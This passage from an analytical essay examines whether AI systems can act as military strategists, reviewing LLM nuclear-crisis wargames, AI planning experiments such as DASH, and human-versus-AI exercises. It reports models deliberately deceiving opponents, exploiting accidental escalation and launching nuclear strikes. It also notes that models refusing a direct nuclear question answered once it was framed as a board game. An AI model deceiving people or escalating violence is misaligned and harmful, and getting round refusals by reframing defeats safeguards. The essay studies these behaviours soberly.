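| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and its rivals pushed it back until it lost. It used or threatened nuclear attack in every game that had a deadline. In one of these, a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat", so it launched one and won the game.

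The sample is small, but the reversal is probably not luck. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would come in its eight games with deadlines.

The deadline itself is less clearly the cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, both leaders read that success required "decisive nuclear action". The instructions for another stated that when a nation faces destruction, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of time and scenario. The contest over minerals is better evidence for the deadline, since its instructions did not mention nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 won both of its games there by using them.

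### Nuclear threats or nuclear use?

Accounts of the tournament differ on what happened in 95% of the games. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats, but the release quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear strikes, meaning strikes on the battlefield rather than on cities, occurred in 95% of games.

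In 20 of the 21 games (95%) in *AI Arms and Influence*, both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. In 20 games, at least one side reached level 450, the first nuclear strike. The rate of first strikes is lower when counted by player instead of by game. Claude reached level 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, an average of about 76%.

The figure for nuclear use is slightly too high, though, because it includes every move at 450 or above, and two kinds of move in that range are only threats. At 850 a state targets the enemy's cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares to launch and gives a last warning. Payne mentions three cases in which a side apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The count also includes moves that the game's random accidents raised to 450 or above.

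Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Players reached level 1,000, an attack on the enemy's cities, three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower choice. It had chosen level 950 in one case and level 725, a campaign of several tactical strikes, in the other.

### How well the models read each other

Payne checked each model's forecasts against what its opponent did.

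| Model | Average error in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

These scores make the models' forecasts look better than they are, because the conventional moves are close together on the scale. Border incursions count as 50 and all-out conventional war as 100. If a model predicted a border incursion and its opponent launched an all-out conventional war, the forecast would still count as within 50 points, even though the same mistake would be disastrous for a real general.

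The models made their worst forecasting errors when accuracy mattered most. With one turn left in a 12-turn game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points and was close to outright victory. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out and that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behaviour, but it still forecast only a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won outright. Gemini made a similar mistake in two games, where it identified the danger but relied too heavily on GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked.

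All three models also misled their opponents. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but once it was making nuclear moves, it usually did more than it had announced. Claude's private explanation of one such move, quoted in Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), is clear evidence that the deception was deliberate. Claude said that the enemy expected restraint and that a sudden escalation would exploit this mistake.

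The contrast between honest small moves and dishonest large ones is less certain, because an action counted as matching the signal if it was within 50 points of it. Low on the scale, a model could act several steps more violently than it had announced and still count as honest. Between levels 250 and 950, the next step up was at least 100 points away, so going even one step beyond the signal counted as dishonest.

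Claude's opponents never adapted to its habit of going further than it had signaled, although they could see its signals and actions from the previous five turns. The same trick may be much less effective against an enemy staff that studies every defeat.

GPT-5.2's most dramatic surprise may not have been a trick. The model appeared restrained for 18 turns, then launched an attack on turn 19. It had signalled exactly the campaign it chose, but an accident escalated the attack into full-scale nuclear war. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, but leaves open whether it meant to.

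### What the models did about accidents

Accidents are the game's closest equivalent to Clausewitz's friction. Each nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more violent than intended, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was accidental. Accidents occurred at least once in 18 of the 21 games.

The instructions prompted models to consider telling the enemy about an accident, but none ever said plainly that a move had been unintended. Some planned to take advantage of the accident. After one, Gemini wrote in its private reasoning that its opponent would now overestimate its recklessness, and that it would use this impression to keep its gains. Opponents, who could see only the action, treated accidents as deliberate aggression.

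Silence was not obviously foolish, because an enemy has little reason to believe an attacker who claims to have fired by mistake. But the models let friction do more damage than it had to, and a superior strategist should limit that damage better. The game also tests only friction that makes an attack bigger, whereas in war many attacks start late, go to the wrong place or never happen.

### What the rules rewarded

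Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to where they had started, and this made up about 7% of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming".

The models' refusal to concede is less surprising given the rules, because a sensible player who believed the instructions would not concede either. A side that chose a lower action than its enemy lost territory, so a concession could only worsen its score. Players in all seven scenarios also received warnings of grave consequences for the loser, and several scenarios included explicit warnings that backing down would bring further challenges or the loss of allies.

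The scoring rewarded escalation in other ways. In the game between two copies of Claude, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. Two turns later it threatened the enemy's cities while the other copy made a lesser nuclear threat, and it won the game outright. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but the final score counted territory, not surviving soldiers or civilians. Claude's 67% win rate therefore mainly shows that it judged well how much further than its rivals to escalate in a game that rewarded doing so.

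The instructions may also explain some of the models' apparent temperament. They described Beta's leader as unpredictable, cunning and fond of dramatic gestures, so when Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool, it was partly repeating its assigned role. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role, which is a good reason to think that the models differ.

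### Where the escalation comes from

Many researchers blame the texts that models learn from. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a co-author of both 2024 experiments, told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", an American Cold War general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. According to The Decoder, she and her team suspect that the literature on war covers conflict and escalation much more than how crises calm down.

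In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) offer a different explanation. They simulated a crisis between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and let the models set their own goals. The two sides tested nuclear weapons as a show of force but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis again ended peacefully, this time without the tests. The models started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

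League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes more from the game's objectives than from the models' character. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out character as the main cause. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

Payne's results suggest that both explanations are partly right. In his alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The objectives were the same, so the difference must come from the models or from chance. But GPT-5.2 fought very differently when the scenario changed.

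Even the language of the instructions can matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country in the last round of a contest over resources. The country had nuclear weapons and its enemy did not, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times.

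| Claude Sonnet 4.6's position | Launches with English instructions | Launches with Japanese instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with the enemy | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

Two other Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese in at least some positions. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

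The language a model reasoned in had more effect than the language of its instructions. Touchent took the position where Claude was winning easily and added a line to the English instructions, telling Claude to think only in English. The launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. When Touchent instructed it to think in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

Claude's reasoning in Japanese often brought up moral costs and the loss of millions of lives. Such concerns seem to have mattered in English too. In the 30 English runs where Claude was already winning, it launched once in the 13 where it used moral language and 11 times in the other 17.

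This is a serious flaw for a state that wants a machine strategist. The forces, stakes and rules were identical, so a planner with settled aims should give much the same advice in any language. The instructions did not say how much enemy lives mattered, and Claude weighed them differently depending on how it was told to think. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to make this kind of judgement. A government could state its aims more fully, but it would have to check that the model applied them consistently.

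Some variation has no such explanation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research showing that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes a model's decisions. A good strategist may vary its moves on purpose, as in the game of two routes, but it sets the odds itself. A strategist lacks that control if its choices depend on incidental wording, and an enemy who learned which words affect those choices could try to get them into its input.

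Models may also behave differently when a question is not framed as a game. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. All nine answered once he presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. Their moves in such games are therefore uncertain evidence of the advice they would give a real government.

### Newer models

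OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the models in Payne's tournament with newer ones, as he expected. He called for later work to check whether the patterns persist. Touchent tested later versions of Claude, but on a single decision rather than a whole game.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a wargame about a crisis over Greenland. In each game, six of the models played different powers for five rounds. The researchers collected 3,615 games, about 170 times as many as Payne, but still trusted the ranking of the models more than the size of the differences between them. Their game is too unlike Payne's to show whether newer models would repeat his results.

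### Do these games measure strategic skill?

*AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin and Riedl, 2026) describes five ways in which wargames played by language models can go wrong. One is "decision laundering", in which, for instance, a staff uses a game to make a choice it has already made look like an impartial finding. Two others can arise when a language model adjudicates, or rules on what happens after each move. People may be unable to tell why it ruled as it did, and its account of events may escalate a crisis even if the players do not. The fourth is "role collapse", as when a model playing a cautious foreign general slips back into its usual manner. The last is a failure of strategic imagination, since a game cannot reveal a danger that no player or umpire thought of.

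They conclude that no such game should influence military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. For now, they think the games are best used to test the models themselves. Their caution does not come from doubts about AI's ability as a strategist, since an earlier paper by Matlin and colleagues, *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames*, argues that language models are rapidly approaching human experts in strategic planning and will one day surpass them.

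Payne avoided the problems of adjudication by using fixed formulas to decide the results, but the winner is then whichever player does best by those formulas. To test whether a model is a good strategist, researchers need a measure of good strategy that is independent of the game's rules, which most of these experiments lack.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts and counted how often three models chose civilian targets. The averages ranged from 0.9 strikes per simulation for Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 for LLaMA 3.1. He judged these choices against the laws of war. He does not claim to measure whether the models' decisions were strategically correct, because strategic questions rarely have a single right answer.

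Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models belong in professional wargames. Such games are meant to show how people decide, and a language model holds no grudges and does not forget as people do. This is a good argument against using AI to play a human enemy in military exercises. It matters less for a general AI strategist, which would have to beat human leaders but not resemble them. The strategist would still have to predict human leaders, though, and success in predicting other language models is weak evidence that it could.

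Payne makes a good case that his tournament measured skill and not just temperament, because the players had to judge how far to trust an enemy, what the enemy thought of them and when to deceive it. He writes that "this dance of minds is what strategy is all about". The game of two routes supports him, since an attacker gains a great deal by guessing where the defender will be. The Allied deception before the Normandy landings supports him too. In his tournament, the models that forecast more accurately also won more games, but with only three models the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

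Prediction and deception are parts of strategic skill, and these experiments show that language models already have some ability in both. But the models in Payne's games did not have to supply an army, choose where to fight or decide what the war was for. They were also poor at recognising the point beyond which an attack starts to weaken the attacker, a skill Clausewitz thought essential in a commander. They usually pressed on, perhaps because the scoring encouraged it.

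None of these experiments shows a model making better decisions than commanders in war. A fairer test would put a model and experienced officers on opposite sides of the same crisis, under rules that did not favour escalation. It would take about 200 games to reliably tell a player who wins 60% of the time from one who wins half. Two models could easily play that many games against each other, but few armies could spare senior officers for so long.

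## Do AI systems plan military operations better than officers do?

AI systems already draft plans for military operations far faster than people do, and in one American experiment the best of them also made fewer mistakes. But most of this evidence concerns the plans as written. Researchers have barely begun to test whether an AI system's plan would do better than an officer's against an enemy who fights back.

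### How a staff makes a plan

Suppose a brigade receives orders to take a town across a river by Friday. Its staff studies the orders and works out what the brigade must do, what troops it has and what could stop it. The staff then drafts several courses of action, such as rushing the bridge, crossing at a ford upstream or landing troops by helicopter. Officers test each one in a wargame, with some playing the enemy and trying to defeat the plan. They compare the options for speed, risk and likely losses, and the commander picks one.

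Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose uses for AI at every stage of this process. A language model could interpret the orders and draft options, and simulations could test those options. They warn that the whole process depends on forecasting the enemy's plan. If the staff expects the enemy at the bridge but the enemy is waiting at the ford, a well-drafted plan for crossing at the ford may still fail. They add that secrecy makes it hard to judge how good armies' planning systems are.

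COA-GPT, the U.S. Army laboratory's system, already both drafted and tested plans in 2024. Gallitelli criticises its scoring for leaving out friction, but also thinks such systems can reduce the mental load on commanders.

Other projects use AI mainly in the wargame. Human staffs rarely have time to explore every way a plan might branch, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). By the autumn of 2025, the U.S. Army's staff college had built a language-model assistant to help explore these branches. Its designers gave it the exercise scenario, American doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and probability tables for missile attacks. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a November 2025 experiment that used AI in every part of a wargame at once.

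### What counts as a better plan

An experiment can compare human and machine planners on speed, the number of options they produce, judges' approval of those options, or results against a resisting enemy. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on another, since a program could quickly produce many plans that would all fail.

Even expert approval is an imperfect guide to what would work in war. In the game of two routes, most judges would probably approve a plan to take the good road. But a defender who knew this would always guard that road, and the attacker would succeed only 30% of the time.

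### The Air Force's experiments

In 2025, the U.S. Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, software teams had about two weeks to build AI tools for a small part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. The first took place in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force said that AI made planning about seven times as fast in that experiment, with no more mistakes than people made.

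The task in DASH 2 was to match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the programme, on how long people and machines took. The problems in DASH 3, held in September, were broader. American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan an airstrike, reroute aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The table gives the main results.

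| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time and options | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2: accuracy | Similar to the machines | Similar to the people |
| DASH 3: time | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| DASH 3: share of options found workable | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The machines are clearly much faster than people at producing options. The general's figures for DASH 2 imply that they were about 400 times as fast. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the advantage in the number of options at only 30 to one and does not explain how the Air Force counted them.

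However, so many options can be a burden. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer would need more than 50 hours to read one tool's solutions at 30 seconds each.

Someone has to read the machines' plans, or at least the ones the tool ranks highest. According to Claude, some of the plans in DASH 2 were unworkable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and catching them takes expertise. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, although a single adjustment to its algorithm would have raised that to over 90%.

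### How much the 97% means

DASH 3 is the strongest published evidence that a machine can draft better plans than military personnel, not just draft them faster. The figures come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an article by the Air Force's public affairs staff. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself and counted those it considered "viable and tactically valid". Henley does not define that phrase or name the judges. Neither does *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), for which Breaking Defense interviewed the colonel in charge, John Ohlund. It is also unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from machines.

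The comparison is between the best of several tools and human performance in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human crew, or the average tool with human performance in general. The best tool's developers had also converted all the briefing material into a form their software could easily read.

The organisers deliberately made the task hard for people. Participants had about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents to read beforehand, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and one hour to solve the problems. Most knew air operations but not the other kinds of warfare involved. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment also used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data that participants normally used.

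Ohlund said people were often overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas "the computer does not forget". That is an advantage in war, when staffs work under pressure on unfamiliar problems. But an experienced staff working on a familiar problem would presumably have done better than 48%.

Drafting several options also partly makes up for a low success rate. If each human option has an independent 48% chance of being workable, a staff that drafts three will have at least one workable option about 86% of the time (1 − 0.52³). The staff must then identify a workable option, which is one purpose of the wargame. A staff with an hour to spare could identify one much more reliably than a staff that has to act at once.

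Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If she is right, the strongest planner may be a person who corrects an AI's draft. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners.

A follow-up in May 2026, called MASH, linked three tools from different companies, using software from the Air Force Research Laboratory to pass data between them. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one tool identified what the incoming reports referred to, another matched forces to the situation, and the third drafted courses of action. Adam Sochia, a captain who took part, said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment but could complete five or six in that time with the tools. The Air Force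 was still analysing the data and had released no figures on how many of the plans were workable.

### An AI plays Russia in the Arctic

DASH had machines produce plans but did not report how an enemy would have responded to them. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran an exercise in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*).

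In the scenario, Russia anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. NATO had to decide whether it was a commercial venture or a military encroachment. Both sides played five turns with incomplete information. The human players had half an hour per turn to reach a majority decision. If they failed, the alliance took no joint action that turn, though countries could still act alone.

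The institute used a standard version of the model, called ChatGPT 4.0 in the report, with detailed instructions. The instructions assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the most weight on Putin's regime, and set a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A supervisor checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

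The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of the AI's play realistic. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged video to make the boarding look like aggression and used deniable undersea operations. These moves split the NATO players, some of whom wanted to keep pressing while others feared losing the argument in public.

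The AI stayed below the threshold of open war, unlike the models that led nuclear powers in Payne's tournament. It never threatened nuclear use or made a sudden, disproportionate move. Wolfe attributes this caution partly to the penalty for escalation. The experts thought this restraint made the AI too measured to pass for the real Russian government. Some participants also felt that it kept adding pressure regardless of what NATO did.

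A general AI strategist would not need to behave like the Kremlin, but three other faults would matter more:

- It often had no clear goal. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no recognisable Russian aim.
- It got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland, and it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a maritime safety convention that does not provide for such zones.
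- Its Russia suffered no friction. Every turn it produced a neat package of coordinated actions, with none of the supply problems, corruption or misleading reports that hamper real Russian operations.

Better models and instructions might correct all three, since the model was already dated when the game took place. Wolfe suggests giving the AI an explicit objective and realistic limits on its resources.

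The game tested the AI against people who resisted, but its formal measure was whether the attachés and experts found the AI's behaviour plausible. The institute was not trying to evaluate NATO's decisions, and no human team played Russia for comparison. The game shows that a language model can cause experienced officers real difficulty, but not that it caused them more than a Russian staff would have.

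### Tests against an enemy who fights back

A German research project compared tactics in simulated battles between fleets of uncrewed vessels. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that tactics from language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents. The number and quality of the vessels mattered less than how well their capabilities worked together.

This is probably the GhostPlay project. hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026) describes its presentation in Berlin in November by the AI company 21strategies, the Helmut Schmidt University and several defence firms, some of which may have a commercial interest in the result. The battles set AI against AI, so they cannot show how either kind would do against officers. But they suggest that the general-purpose models which seem the natural basis for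 an AI strategist are not yet the best tacticians. (A general AI strategist could, of course, leave tactics to specialised programs, as a human commander would.)

The U.S. Marine Corps has begun an online tournament, Mindgame, in which people play against an AI. It runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results were public in its first few days. According to *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026), it is open to serving and reserve members of the American military, government civilians and defence contractors. They play scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Between games they can discuss their mistakes with a language model that has access to the game data.

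Their opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, who also co-created the Fog of War chess program Obscuro. Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* explains that Sandholm set up the company to apply the methods behind his poker program Libratus to wargames and military simulations. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave the company a $10 million contract. The Marine Corps says the program uses game theory to anticipate its opponents and adapts its plans during play instead of following a fixed script.

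Unlike the DASH experiments, Mindgame measures results against a human enemy who is trying to win. It also lasts four months, which gives players time to search for weaknesses like the one that let amateurs beat superhuman Go programs. If the AI wins in December but loses in March, the players have probably adapted. Wins in March would therefore be much stronger evidence of its skill than wins in December.

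The results will be hard to interpret if one side in a scenario starts with an advantage. If that side would win 70% of games between equal players, an AI that always played it could win 70% of its games with no more skill than its opponents. The same AI would win half its games if it played both sides equally often. Marine Corps University deals with this problem in its annual tournament for human players by having opponents play two games at once, so that each plays both sides.

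Strategy Robot's program is specialised AI. The university describes the tournament's software, Command Professional Edition, as mainly tactical and operational, although it can also simulate strategy. A win for the program would be good evidence that specialised AI can fight engagements well, and perhaps conduct campaigns. It would be a weak argument for handing a whole war to a general AI strategist, because a human commander could use such a program too.

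### Does fast planning help when execution is slow?

Faster planning helps an army little if most of the delay comes from something else. If aircraft need three hours to arm, take off and reach a target, cutting the planning time from 19 minutes to one, as in DASH 3, saves only about 9% of the total. Breaking Defense notes that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long, drafting instantly would save less than 8% of the time.

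The steps probably don't take equally long. Sochia estimated from MASH that his team completed at least five assignments in the time of one. If he is right, the work that the tools took over must have filled at least 80% of that time. But his estimate covers the battle managers' own work, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a general. Preparing five times as many options could mean a longer wait for the general's decision.

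Speed matters much more when the opportunity is brief. Suppose a missile launcher will move in 30 minutes, and a nearby aircraft can hit it 15 minutes after receiving a plan. If a staff takes 19 minutes to plan, the strike will come four minutes too late, but a machine that takes one minute will leave enough time.

The best reply to the objection is that slow and unreliable execution is a reason to replan quickly. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and support needs. A machine can prepare many of these routes in advance, so the crew still has choices when something goes wrong.

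The earlier plan of 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, shows how much faster replanning can help. Suppose the operation can still succeed if it finishes up to an hour late. After each failed step, the staff must make a new plan, and the troops then need 20 minutes to try again. A staff that replans in 19 minutes has time for one retry, which raises the operation's chance of success from 36% to about 72%. A machine that replans in one minute has time for two, which raises it to about 91%.

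Much of that gain can disappear if people have to check the machine's work. If an officer spends ten minutes examining each new plan, a retry takes 31 minutes instead of 21, which again leaves time for only one retry. The chance of success falls back to 72%, the same as for the human staff. Claude expects such checks to be necessary for the foreseeable future.

The gain also disappears if the retries are slow. Suppose each takes two hours, perhaps because a convoy has to come by another road, and the operation can run at most five hours late. A staff that replans in 19 minutes and a machine that replans in one would each have time for two retries and succeed about 91% of the time.
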